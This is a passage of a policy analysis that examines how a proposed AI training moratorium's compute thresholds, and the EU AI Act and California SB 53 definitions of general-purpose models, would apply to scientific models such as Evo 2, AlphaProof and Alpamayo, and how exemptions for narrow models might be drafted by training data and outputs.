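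The limit would rule out the same step for the larger Evo 2, because extending its training by half would take about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, eleven times the permitted amount. With 10^23 FLOP, its developers could add only about 420 billion training tokens, less than 5% of the original number.

The rule has a stranger effect on xTrimoPGLM-100B. Its developers trained it on about a trillion tokens. The draft would forbid them from training it on another half a trillion, which would take 3 × 10^23 FLOP. But with approval, they could get much the same model by training a new one of the same size from scratch on all 1.5 trillion tokens. That would take 9 × 10^23 FLOP, which is three times the compute but still under the Strict Threshold.

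A developer might also try to split the extra training into several runs of just under 10^23 FLOP. Article IV limits each run, and the draft does not say that the compute from successive runs on the same model is added together. Without such a rule, the limit is easy to avoid, but applying one would require a record of all the training that anyone had given each openly available model.

Most ordinary fine-tuning would fall below the limits. Epoch AI counted 253 fine-tuned models in its survey, about one in five of the models covered, and 58 of them started from a version of ESM-2. Heim and Koessler estimate that fine-tuning takes around 1% of the original training compute. At that rate, adapting a model of ESM-2's size would take roughly 10^20 FLOP, but a thorough adaptation of the larger Evo 2 would take about 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP and could need approval and monitoring.

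### How fast biology models are growing

The compute used to train biological sequence models grew eight- to tenfold a year between about 2018 and early 2024, Epoch AI estimated at the time. Using a larger dataset in 2025, Villalobos and Atanasov found that most of this growth came between 2017 and 2021, and that growth then slowed.

Epoch AI's analysis of the slowdown estimates that compute for the largest protein and DNA language models has grown about 3.7-fold a year since 2021 (uncertainty range 2.0 to 6.0). For specialised predictors such as AlphaFold, it estimates growth of about 2.2-fold a year since 2022 (range 1.1 to 7.4). Neither rate is very reliable, because each is based on fewer than twenty models, and changing how many of the largest models are included moves the second rate from 2.2 to 4.3.

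These growth rates give only rough dates. If the training compute of the largest sequence models had grown 3.7-fold a year from Evo 2's release in early 2025, one would have passed 10^25 FLOP in about 14 months and would pass 10^26 in early 2028. At twofold growth, reaching 10^25 would take a little over two years and reaching 10^26 five and a half. Epoch AI's 2026 survey still put the top of the range at around 10^24, so the faster schedule already looks too fast. But Evo 2 took about 170 times as much compute as Evo 1, and a single jump of that size can put a model years ahead of its field. The survey could also have missed models, because Epoch AI knows little about what drug and biotechnology companies train in-house.

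The relevant limit for specialised structure predictors is the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP. If the largest still use about a tenth as much training compute as the largest sequence models, they are now at around 10^23 FLOP. At 2.2-fold annual growth, they would cross the threshold in about three years, though the full range of growth rates gives anything from just over a year to 24 years. Scher and colleagues expect their proposed halt might last for decades, so even fairly slow growth would take structure predictors to the threshold during the halt.

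Scientific models could also exceed the limits if the thresholds were lowered. The draft lets the head of its technical body change the thresholds immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, though the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. If officials cut the Strict Threshold to a third of its level in a year, to offset the recent rate of improvement in language-model algorithms, a new model trained with as much compute as xTrimoPGLM-100B would exceed it.

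### Data or money?

Cost is an obstacle for universities, which produce most biology models. Epoch AI estimates that a 10^24 FLOP run would cost in the high millions of dollars, but it thinks the availability and quality of data limit the field more than compute does.

The supply of sequence data is not the main obstacle to training larger protein models. In early 2024, Epoch AI estimated that public databases held about 7 billion distinct protein sequences, about ten times as many as the leading models had used. Using all of them, and enlarging the model in proportion, would take a hundred times the compute, or 6 × 10^25 FLOP starting from xTrimoPGLM-100B. Ali Madani of Profluent, a company that designs proteins with AI, told Fortune (2025) that protein models are not close to exhausting the available data. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but Epoch AI's count supports his claim.

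However, much of this data may be of little use for training. Many protein sequences come from bulk sequencing of soil or seawater, and are often incomplete and not labelled with the protein's function. Brixi and colleagues found that training on long stretches of raw DNA from plants, animals and other complex organisms gave poor results because most of that DNA lies outside genes, so they had to weight the data towards genes and the DNA around them.

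Protein structure predictors face a tighter limit on training data. The main archive of experimentally measured protein structures held about 213,000 entries in early 2024 and was growing by only 6.5% a year, because determining each structure takes slow laboratory work. Developers can also train on the hundreds of millions of structures that other models have predicted, but these carry over those models' errors.

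New data alone would not sustain the recent growth in training compute. GenBank, a large DNA archive, grew by 31% between 2022 and 2023. If developers enlarged their models at the same pace as their data, compute would rise by about 70% a year, well short of the recent trend of 3.7-fold a year. To grow faster, developers would have to use existing data they haven't yet trained on, train repeatedly on the same data, or build models that are large for the data they have. At 70% a year, Evo 2's successors would reach 10^25 FLOP in just under three years.

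### Would better methods make growth unnecessary?

A ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP would do little harm to science if science can progress without larger runs. There is decent evidence that it can. A moratorium would leave existing models in use, and researchers can build on them with little compute. *Evolutionary profiles for protein fitness prediction* describes a model that predicts how well altered proteins work. Its developers kept ESM-2 and another protein model fixed and trained only some additional layers, which took about five hours on four chips. Even if each chip had run at an H100's full speed, the training would have used less than 10^20 FLOP.

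A smaller model can also be better at a particular job. *Beyond the Black Box* compared several tools on mutations in one human gene linked to a blood vessel disorder, using a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AlphaMissense, which DeepMind adapted from AlphaFold to judge mutations, scored 0.935, while the smaller version of Evo 2 scored 0.708. The comparison covers only 39 mutations, 11 of them classed as harmless, so it is weak evidence about genes in general. But it shows that a broader model is not always the better choice for a doctor interpreting a genetic test.

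Researchers can also use compute after training, when none of the thresholds apply. To design DNA with a chosen pattern of open and closed regions, Brixi and colleagues had Evo 2 propose many short pieces at a time, used two other models to score them, and kept the best. The designs matched the target more closely when Evo 2 made more proposals, although the scores came from models rather than living cells.

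Efficiency gains do not always reduce the demand for compute, though. Developers of language models have used such gains to build more capable models, and Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Biologists might also use efficiency gains to build more capable models if they had the money.

Larger biology models still seem to perform better. xTrimoPGLM-100B beats the smaller ESM-2 on most benchmark tasks. When Brixi and colleagues had the larger Evo 2 generate DNA on the scale of a small bacterial genome, nearly 70% of the genes resembled known protein families, compared with 18% for Evo 1. Evo 2 also had broader data and a newer design, so compute cannot explain all of the improvement. According to the notes in the *Evo 2* code repository, a later version with 20 billion parameters matches the 40-billion version and runs twice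 as fast. That speedup is little evidence of whether anyone could have trained the smaller version without first building the larger one.

The argument that models need not grow is therefore fairly good for judging mutations and predicting how proteins behave, where small models can draw on existing large ones, but weaker for designing whole genomes. Better methods also have to be legal to use. Above 10^22 FLOP, the MIRI draft's whitelist could delay a more efficient design, even one whose only advantage is keeping a run under the Strict Threshold.

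## How do AI laws separate general-purpose models from specialised ones?

The moratorium proposals rely on the word "general" without defining it. Lawmakers in the EU and California had to define it because their laws put duties on the developers of general-purpose models. Those duties are mainly to document models, assess their risks and report incidents, and neither law forbids training a model. Anyone who borrows the wording for a treaty therefore has to ask whether it would also work in a ban.

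### The EU definition

Article 3(63) of the EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality", is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be built into a variety of other systems. The definition describes what the model can do and does not mention the developer's intentions. It also sets no threshold for how much generality is significant or how many tasks make a wide range.

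Under Recital 98, in the Act's preamble, models count as general if they have at least a billion parameters and learned from a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale". In self-supervision, a model learns by predicting parts of its training data, such as the next word, so nobody has to label the examples. Both large language models and Evo 2 fit this description.

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set a more specific test, under which a model is indicatively general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission chose these two features because developers can check them easily, having decided that it was not feasible to list the capabilities a general-purpose model must have. Language can be written or spoken, and it includes computer code. The Commission singles it out because models can use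 language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and no other kind of output gives them such a wide range of abilities.

In its answers to common questions, the European Commission calls the criterion "not an absolute rule". A model that meets it is still not general-purpose if, exceptionally, it can do only a narrow set of tasks. A model that fails it can still be general-purpose if, exceptionally, it is able to do a wide range. The guidelines give examples, and in each of these the hypothetical model took 10^24 FLOP to train:

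| What the model does | Does it meet the criterion, in the Commission's view? | Is it general-purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Generates text, after training on a broad range of writing | Yes | Probably |
| Transcribes speech | Yes | No, if it does little else competently |
| Reads text aloud | Yes | No, on the same condition |
| Sharpens images or fills in missing parts | Yes | No, on the same condition |
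| Makes music or sound effects | Yes | No, on the same condition |
| Plays chess or video games | No | No, on the same condition |
| Models the weather or physical systems | No | No, on the same condition |

The weather and chess models fail the criterion because of the kind of output they produce, which their developers know before training starts. The transcription model meets the criterion and is excluded only if it can do little else well, which nobody can confirm until the model can be tested. The sound-effects model can produce speech, but the speech is too incoherent for even a brief conversation, so competence matters as well as the kind of output.

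The Commission does not apply its criterion quite consistently. The criterion mentions only images made from text, yet the Commission treats a tool that sharpens existing images as meeting it. This makes no difference in the guidelines, because the exception gives the same result either way. Under a ban, the developer of an image tool would need to know which reading was right.

### Where the threshold came from

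The consultation draft of spring 2025 set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP, as Freshfields notes. That draft already paired compute with the ability to generate text or images, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), so the main change was the tenfold rise to 10^23 FLOP. The European Commission explains that several of its original reference models had used less than 10^23 FLOP, but academic groups and research non-profits had built them purely for research, so it considered them unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover.

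The final guidelines use eight reference models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Their training compute ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The threshold therefore roughly reflects the compute needed to train a billion-parameter model on a large dataset. This is a sensible way to spare universities paperwork, but it is not an estimate of how much compute makes a model dangerous or makes a DNA model general.

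### The one-third rule for modified models

Under EU law, a company that fine-tunes someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission. Even then, the company only has to document its changes and the new training data. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the threshold is a proxy for a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. If the company cannot be expected to know or estimate the original compute, fallback thresholds apply.

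A hospital that adapts a general-purpose model to X-rays with 1% of the original compute is far below the one-third threshold. But the threshold determines who has to do the paperwork, so being below it does not make the adapted model narrow. When the original developer adapts the model, the Commission treats everything after the main pre-training run, including fine-tuning for a speciality, as part of the same model's lifecycle.

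A relative limit, such as the EU's one third of the original model's training compute, gives very different results from the MIRI draft's flat cap of 10^23 FLOP on further training. A third of Evo 2's training compute is about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, seven times the flat cap. For the much smaller Evo 1, a third is about 4 × 10^21 FLOP. The extra training that produced Evo 1.5 exceeded that amount but not the flat cap. The EU's fraction is reasonable for deciding when a modified model has become someone else's responsibility, but it would be a poor limit in a moratorium, because a third of a 10^26 FLOP model's compute is more than thirty times the Strict Threshold.

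### California's three conditions

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to be transparent and report critical safety incidents, protects whistleblowers, and sets civil penalties for breaches, according to Morrison Foerster's *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum said in *California's SB 53* that New York's RAISE Act could become the second major state law on frontier models. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

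SB 53 applies to foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. DLA Piper (2025) notes that this threshold comes from a since-rescinded executive order by President Biden and is higher than the 10^25 FLOP at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Under the definition quoted in Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), a foundation model must meet three conditions. Its training data must be broad, its developer must have designed it to produce general output, and it must be "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks". These conditions concern data, design intent and ability respectively, though the third may require only potential, since an adaptable model may need more work before it can do a given task.

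Because a model has to meet all three conditions, a developer can escape the definition by showing that the model fails any one of them. For example, someone who trained a huge model on web text could argue that they designed it only to read X-rays. Developers have limited reason to try this under SB 53, since success would save them some reports. They would have more reason under a moratorium, where success would make an otherwise illegal training run legal.

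Requiring only one of the three conditions would close that gap, but it would also cover more scientific models. Evo 2 can be adapted to many tasks within biology, so it might then count as a foundation model even though it was trained only on DNA. Nobody has had to settle such questions in California, because none of the scientific models described so far comes near 10^26 FLOP.

### A test of behaviour

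A draft US Senate bill distinguishes specialised services from chatbots by how the finished product behaves. Senator Marsha Blackburn's *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence* would require chatbot developers to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm to users. Its definition of a chatbot excludes a service that gives only "contextualized replies" and is "unable to respond on a range of topics outside of a narrow specified purpose". In March 2026 the text was still an early draft, with blanks for the bill number and committee.

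This wording is attractive because anyone can test it. If an airline's booking assistant cannot discuss medicine, it is probably outside the definition. However, a company can build such an assistant by telling a general-purpose model to refuse other subjects. The service is then narrow, but the model is still general-purpose, and whoever holds the weights can remove the instructions. It makes sense for Blackburn to look at the service because she wants to protect the people who use it, but a moratorium applies to the model.

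The wordings also differ in how early an official could apply them:

| Wording | What it tests | Could an official apply it before training? |
|---|---|---|
| "Significant generality" and "a wide range of distinct tasks" (AI Act) | Ability | Only by forecasting |
| More than 10^23 FLOP, and generates language, or images or video from text (EU guidelines) | Compute and outputs | Yes |
| "A broad set of data" (SB 53) | Data | Yes, with access to the data |
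| "Designed for generality of output" (SB 53) | Design intent | Partly, from plans and code |
| "Adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks" (SB 53) | Ability | Only by forecasting |
| "Unable to respond" outside a narrow purpose (Senate draft) | Behaviour of a product | No |

### Three systems under the EU test

Training the genome model Evo 2 took more than twenty times the compute set as the European Commission's threshold for general-purpose models. However, Evo 2 generates DNA sequences, which do not count as language under the Commission's criterion because a model cannot use them to hold a conversation or explain its reasoning. By this criterion, Evo 2 therefore appears to be a specialised model.

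Evo 2 would probably stay outside the general-purpose category, but this is not certain. Recital 98, read literally, covers it, and the exception for unusually versatile models might apply, since Bengio and colleagues class it as general-purpose AI. The Commission seems to take a more relaxed view, since it treats "weather patterns or physical systems" as a narrow set of tasks, but none of its examples comes from biology.

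A speech recogniser trained with less than 10^23 FLOP does not meet the criterion, so it needs no exception. A larger one relies on the exception and could lose it if the developer added features. Adding only translation might still leave it with a narrow set of tasks, but that would be harder to argue if it also summarised meetings and answered questions about them.

Suppose a company trains a large language model from scratch on medical journals and textbooks, using 5 × 10^23 FLOP. The model meets the criterion. The exception doesn't depend on the model's purpose or data, though both are narrow. The model can probably answer questions, summarise records, draft letters to patients and explain a diagnosis in simpler words. Those look like distinct tasks even though they all concern medicine, so the company would struggle to show that the model is not general-purpose.

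California's wording might lead to a different result if the medical model were large enough for SB 53 to apply. The company could argue that medical texts are not a broad set of data, or that it did not design the model for generality. The choice between copying the EU's definition and copying California's could therefore determine whether a treaty exempts a product that many people would expect a carve-out to protect.

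### Why the wording may fail in a ban

Mistakes about which models are covered are much less serious under a disclosure law. If the company behind the medical model wrongly concludes that it is covered, it writes technical documentation, adopts a copyright policy and publishes a summary of its training data. If it wrongly concludes that it is not covered, the Commission can correct the error later. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that amendments that took effect six days earlier postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but did not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models.

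Under a moratorium, misclassifying a specialised medical model as general-purpose would stop its development altogether. The opposite mistake would let someone create a general-purpose model above the limit, and a fine would not undo that. Inspectors could seize the weights if they found every copy, but the developer might already have shared them.

Developers also classify their own models, at least initially. The EU requires them to notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model reaches 10^25 FLOP, but a developer that considers its model narrow would see no duty to notify, however large the model. Even an honest developer can get this wrong, because "significant generality" has no measure. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) says the term "remains undefined" and leaves organisations uncertain.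 It adds that the vagueness is probably deliberate, to leave room for rapid change. The Commission may use benchmarks to decide in future, but has not yet chosen any.

A more basic difficulty is that the AI Act mainly regulates models once companies place them on the market. Article 3(63) leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. A moratorium that copied this exception would exempt every model during training, since a model being trained is still in development.

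The boundary is contested even in the EU. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models that companies never release. Her example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI reported that a research model it used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. The Commission already counts some internal use, such as use in processes essential to a service for customers, as placing a model on the market. None of this would help an inspector decide whether a training run may start.

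### The case for vague standards

Defenders of such wording can reply that regulators routinely apply imprecise standards. Blackburn's draft relies on "reasonable care", which has no numerical measure either, and courts have long applied that standard. A precise rule can be worse than a vague one if developers can design around it, and a treaty meant to last for decades will have to cover systems that its drafters did not foresee.

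The EU has also found ways to make vague terms harder to abuse. Its rules for high-risk AI systems depend on a system's "intended purpose". Under draft guidance of May 2026, the Commission would determine that purpose from instructions, sales material and technical documents, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*. If a company presents a system as broadly applicable and does not exclude high-risk uses, the system would count as high-risk. The Commission would also assess a system split into several parts as a whole, so that companies could not avoid the rules by splitting it up, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*.

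These methods work partly because companies want to sell their products. A company that describes a system as suitable only for scheduling meetings will struggle to sell it for screening job applicants. A developer that declares a general-purpose training run to be medical research gives up much less, because it still gets the weights and may never need to advertise them.

The EU's procedure for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is a better template for a treaty. The European Commission presumes that such a model is among the most advanced, and the developer has to supply evidence to the contrary. Developers should estimate their compute before the main training run and notify the Commission within two weeks if they expect to cross the threshold. They can support an objection with forecast benchmark results, and the Commission strongly advises them to also describe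 the model's design, training data, inputs and outputs.

An objection does not suspend the developer's duties while the Commission considers it. Safeguards the developer has added or plans to add are not grounds for an exemption. If the Commission accepts an objection and the facts then change substantially, the developer must notify the Commission again and may lose the exemption.

A moratorium could use the same procedure for narrow models. Officials would presume that any run above the limit was general unless the developer proved otherwise before training, and would withdraw permission if the data or design changed. This would answer much of the objection about developers classifying themselves, and it would make the vagueness less dangerous because doubtful cases would wait for a decision. But the burden would fall on scientists with unusual models, and officials would still have to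 predict what a model will be able to do from its planned training data and outputs.

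## Can narrowness be defined by training data and outputs?

Officials can examine a model's planned training data and outputs before a run begins, so a treaty could use either as the test for an exemption. A data rule would exempt a model trained only on listed kinds of data, such as protein sequences, X-ray images or weather reanalysis (reconstructions of past weather that combine observations with a physics simulation). An output rule would exempt a model that can produce only listed kinds of output, such as protein structures, scores for named diseases, or temperatures on a grid. The EU's guidelines already use a version of the output rule.

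Both rules would fit into the MIRI draft with little change. Scher and colleagues would require developers to report all training code and data before any run above 10^22 FLOP, and to give the treaty's staff supervised access to the data. The code specifies what the model can output. Inspectors would already have to review the code and the data, so they could apply either rule without forecasting the model's abilities, provided developers report honestly.

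### Vocabularies and output layers

A language model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary. An embedding layer turns each incoming token into a list of numbers, and many more layers transform those numbers. An output layer then turns the result into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the program uses the scores to pick the next token. If the vocabulary contains only the four letters of DNA, the model produces four scores at each step and can't write in English, because it can only output those letters. A weather model needs no vocabulary, since its output layer returns temperatures and pressures directly.

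An output rule mainly restricts the last layer, which is easy to replace. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) moved models from one kind of data to another by replacing the embedding and output layers, keeping all the other weights, and continuing the training. A developer could exploit this by training a huge network to read the whole web and return a single relevance score. The network would satisfy an output rule that allowed such scores, and the developer could later attach an output layer for words.

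A rule on training data is harder to get around than a rule on outputs because it restricts the data that shapes all of a model's weights. A model that has never processed text has not learned about law or software, or how to follow instructions, so it has no obvious way to develop general reasoning. This argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is mixed.

### Can a model learn to reason without text?

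In *Pre-Training a Language Model Without Human Language*, Chiang and Lee (2020) pre-trained small transformers of about 110 million parameters on various kinds of data. They then fine-tuned each model on eight English language tasks and averaged its scores.

| Pre-training data | Average score on English tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 0.54 |
| Protein sequences | 0.55 |
| Program code without comments | 0.56 |
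| Random tokens | 0.58 |
| Artificial sequences with nested pairs of tokens | 0.66 |
| Kannada, an Indian language | 0.67 |
| English | 0.72 |

Protein sequences helped less than random tokens did, possibly because the protein alphabet is small and leaves most of the vocabulary untrained. Chiang and Lee tested this explanation by copying the trained embeddings to the unused tokens. This raised the score of a model trained on artificial data with only 50 distinct tokens from 0.54 to 0.62, but the protein model still scored poorly. The result supports a rule based on training data for protein models, although the model tested was trained on only 36 million tokens, about 1/250,000 as many as Evo 2.

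The nested sequences are a reason for caution, however, because training on them prepared a model for English almost as well as training on Kannada did, even though they have no meaning.

Lee and colleagues found something similar with cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change state according to their neighbours' states. They generated each training sequence with a different rule, so a model had to work out the rule from the sequence itself. After training on 164 million tokens of these sequences, models of up to 3 billion parameters learned language up to 1.6 times as fast. Training first on 1.6 billion tokens of web text instead helped less. The effect on reasoning was small, with the share of school maths problems solved within 32 attempts rising from 36.6% to 37.9%.

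Other studies find that models can gain useful abilities from training without text. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that particular kinds of algorithm-generated data improve particular reasoning skills in small transformers. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) finds that the benefits of such data survive later fine-tuning.

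Evo 2 shows a little abstract reasoning with no language training. Breslow and colleagues gave it examples of hidden rules for transforming eight-bit strings, such as reversing the string, with the bits written as DNA letters. Evo 2 then had to apply the rule to a new string. Its accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of examples doubled, as it did for the language model Qwen3. But with only one example, Evo 2 did far worse than guessing the most common answer. It did best on rules that involved copying or local changes.

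So the evidence supports the claim that a text-free model still needs training on language before it becomes a useful language model, but not the stronger claim that a model can't learn any reasoning without text. These studies didn't test whether a very large text-free run would make the language training much shorter. Lee and colleagues hope eventually to pre-train models entirely on synthetic data and then add a small, curated set of text. If that works, an exemption based on training data could cover the most expensive part of building a general-purpose model.

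### Computer code and mathematical proof

Computer code is a problem for both a rule that lists permitted training data and one that lists permitted outputs. Code comes with a lot of English comments and documentation, so a data rule that permits code also lets in much English text. Removing the comments would help, but permitting code as an output is a more basic problem, because a program can do anything a computer can do. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress before AI can automate AI research, much of which consists of writing code. The safest course is to leave code off both lists. Programmers would then have to use existing models or small new ones.

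Mathematical proof looks more promising. AlphaProof, a theorem prover from Google DeepMind, proposes proof steps in Lean, a formal language for mathematics whose software checks each step and rejects invalid ones. But Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, report that they first trained AlphaProof's network on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text. A data rule that covers every stage of training would therefore exclude AlphaProof. An output rule that lists Lean proof steps as a permitted output would admit it, although the network writes each step as text. The restriction to mathematics comes from Lean's checker, which a developer can disconnect.

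A prover like AlphaProof could well need an exemption. Its main training phase took about 80,000 chip-days on Google's TPUs. If each chip averaged a quarter of an H100's top speed, the phase used about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, above the Strict Threshold.

Small provers need no exemption, but they use text too. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes a prover built from scratch with less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's compute. The prover solves 50.8% of a standard set of olympiad and undergraduate problems within 16 attempts. Its training starts with general mathematical text, and its vocabulary comes from GPT-2, an early language model. BFS-Prover-V2, which has a reported score of 86.1% on the same benchmark, started from the general language model Qwen2.5. Kripner and Straka point out that outsiders cannot audit that model's undisclosed training data.

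### Games and learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. A chess program that learns by playing against itself has no collected data set, so a rule about training data has nothing to apply to. A rule about outputs works well for this program because it can only produce chess moves.

A rule that only banned training on text would exempt far too much. David Silver, who helped build DeepMind's game-playing systems, founded Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in seed funding. Its stated mission is to create superintelligence through reinforcement learning (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* contrasts this approach with training mainly on internet text. Nobody knows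 whether it will work, but a treaty against superintelligence should not exempt an attempt to build it just because the system isn't trained on text.

Drafters can fix this by treating the environment a system learns in as its training data. The list could include chess, Go, or a simulator of one kind of factory machine, and leave out simulated worlds with open-ended tasks. Inspectors could read the environment's code before the run, just as they would inspect a data set.

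### Driving and robots

A self-driving model has a narrow final output, the path the car should take. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes Nvidia's Alpamayo system, in which a vision-language model first writes out its reasoning in words and a second module then produces the path. A rule based only on that final output would exempt the whole system, including its vision-language model.

Removing the language model afterwards would not be simple. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) identifies the 36-block transformer language decoder as the part that does the reasoning. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that each layer of the path-planning module uses the internal state of the corresponding language layer.

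A data rule would exclude Alpamayo and admit a driving model trained only on road footage and steering records. The list would have to specify footage from vehicle cameras, because "video" would also cover internet video, which shows almost everything people do, often with speech and captions. Even road footage includes signs and advertisements, so a complete ban on text would be hard to apply to it.

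An output rule is harder to apply to robots. A robot's outputs are motor commands, which are less specialised than they sound, because a robot that can move its fingers can type. Listing motor commands as an exempt output would therefore exempt a robot capable of almost any physical task. The drafters could limit the exemption to robots that do one job, such as sorting parcels, but the test would then depend on purpose as well as output.

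### Data from a general-purpose model

Both rules can also fail when a general-purpose model writes the training data. AlphaProof practised on about 80 million problems in Lean, which a model based on Google's Gemini had translated from about 1 million problems in ordinary language. A rule that permitted Lean problems would allow this data. That seems harmless in this case, but a developer could also have a general-purpose model write lessons on other subjects in a permitted format.

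In an extreme case, someone could spell English in DNA letters. Each letter can encode two bits, so four letters are enough for one ordinary English character. A data set of 9.3 trillion letters, the size of Evo 2's, could hold about 2.3 trillion characters of English. A model trained on it would read and write only A, C, G and T, so it would satisfy carelessly worded rules on training data and outputs. Anyone who knew the encoding could translate its answers into English. A data rule therefore has to specify where the data come from as well as which symbols they use.

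### A rule in two sentences

A first attempt at combining the rules might read:

> A training run is exempt if all of its data are of kinds listed in the annex. The trained model must produce only outputs of kinds listed in the annex.

Suppose the annex lists three kinds of training data: weather reanalysis, Lean problems, and road footage with driving records. It also lists three kinds of output: weather fields, Lean proof steps, and vehicle paths.

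A weather model trained on reanalysis passes a test based on training data and outputs. Unfortunately, so does the largest stage of AlphaProof's training, because that stage used Lean problems and the training on text came earlier. By the rule of thumb, the text stage took about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, which is too little to need permission. Alpamayo fails only because its driving data include written explanations of the car's decisions. A developer who started from the same vision-language model and left out the explanations could pass, at least if only the car's final path counted as output.

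The repaired version covers earlier training, the source of the data and outputs inside the system:

> A training run is exempt if it meets two conditions. First, all the data that have ever shaped the model's weights come from instruments, simulators and archives listed in the annex, and no general-purpose model generated any of them. Second, every output layer, including any used only inside the system, produces only outputs listed in the annex.

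The weather model still passes, because a physics simulator is not a general-purpose model. AlphaProof and any driving model built on a language model now fail. A driving model trained only on road footage and steering records passes, and so does a prover that learns only from human-written Lean proofs. Such a prover would probably be much weaker, though, because Lean's main library contains only about 255,000 proofs.

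The repaired rule suits fields whose data come mostly from instruments, such as weather forecasting and medical imaging. Developers of theorem provers and language-based driving systems would have to seek individual exemptions. They could reasonably object that a prover with AlphaProof's 3 billion parameters poses no threat, but a rule that allowed AlphaProof's mix of code and mathematical text would need a size limit to exclude much larger models trained on the same mix.

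### How much text is too much?

A strict ban on text would exclude some ordinary scientific data. X-rays often carry letters that mark the patient's left or right side, and sequence archives include species names. Drafters may therefore want to allow a small share of text.

US investment law already uses a loosely worded data test. A US Treasury rule, in effect since January 2025, restricts certain American investments in technology companies linked to countries of concern. According to the National Law Review, the rule prohibits some transactions involving AI trained on "primarily biological sequence data" above a set amount of compute. "Primarily" makes sense in a restriction, because a developer can't avoid it by adding a little text, but in an exemption it could admit a model whose training data is almost half text.

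Even 1% of a model's training data can be enough to train a language model. For a developer using 9 trillion tokens, 1% is 90 billion. Lee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on 98 billion tokens of web text, following the common guideline of 20 or more tokens per parameter. By that guideline, 90 billion tokens would be enough for a 4.5-billion-parameter model.

This objection is less serious than it sounds for a model of Evo 2's size. A 40-billion-parameter model would take about 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP to process 90 billion tokens of text. The MIRI draft would let the same developer, with approval, use about 45 times as much compute on a model trained entirely on text. But the allowance grows with the size of the run, and 1% of an exempt run of 10^26 FLOP would be 10^24 FLOP, the most the draft allows for any new general-purpose model.

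An absolute cap would work better than a percentage. One option is to limit the compute used for training on text to 10^22 FLOP, the amount anyone may use without approval. A 40-billion-parameter model could then train on about 42 billion tokens of text, counting repeats. A model ten times as large could train on only 4.2 billion.

Such a cap could be too loose because a model already trained on other data may learn more from the same amount of text. The cellular automata results suggest an advantage of up to 1.6 times, and halving the cap would more than offset that. But if developers learn to convert a large model trained without text by using a small amount of well-chosen text, even a cap of a few billion tokens could be too high.

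For many scientific models, drafters could avoid the problem by allowing only labels from a fixed list, such as species, diseases and the sides of the body. A classifier can learn to identify pneumonia in images without free text, but this rule would exclude a model that has to read radiologists' reports.

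## How should scientific models that also handle language be classed?

A strict ban on text would exclude many models besides those that read radiologists' reports. Many developers now train one model on both text and scientific data such as molecules, genomes or sensor readings. The text makes these models more useful to scientists, but it may also give them the broad abilities that a moratorium aims to limit.

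### Why scientists add language

*NatureLM* (NatureLM team, 2025) describes a family of Microsoft models that let a chemist specify in words what a new molecule should do. A model trained only on proteins or DNA can score or continue a sequence, but it can't take such requests. The team fine-tuned its models on about 5.1 million pairs of instructions and responses, covering more than 60 kinds of task. In one task, the user asks for a guide RNA, the short molecule that directs gene-editing machinery to a chosen stretch of DNA.

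Scientific papers also contain facts that sequences lack, such as what a drug treats. To connect these facts to sequences, the NatureLM team used software to find the names of molecules and proteins in papers, and inserted each one's structure, written in a text notation. For example, a sentence about a clinical trial of povidone iodine then includes the compound's chemical structure beside its name.

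Language can also link fields that use different notations. *TheBioCollection* (2026) describes a growing body of work in which one model reads and generates molecules, proteins and genetic sequences through a shared language interface. Such a model can also explain its answers. When the NatureLM team asked whether a drug that blocks a certain protein would restore the function of immune cells, the model answered correctly and gave its reasoning. How well these models understand the sequences themselves is still an open question, according to *Lost in Tokenization* (2025).

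### A language model with further scientific training

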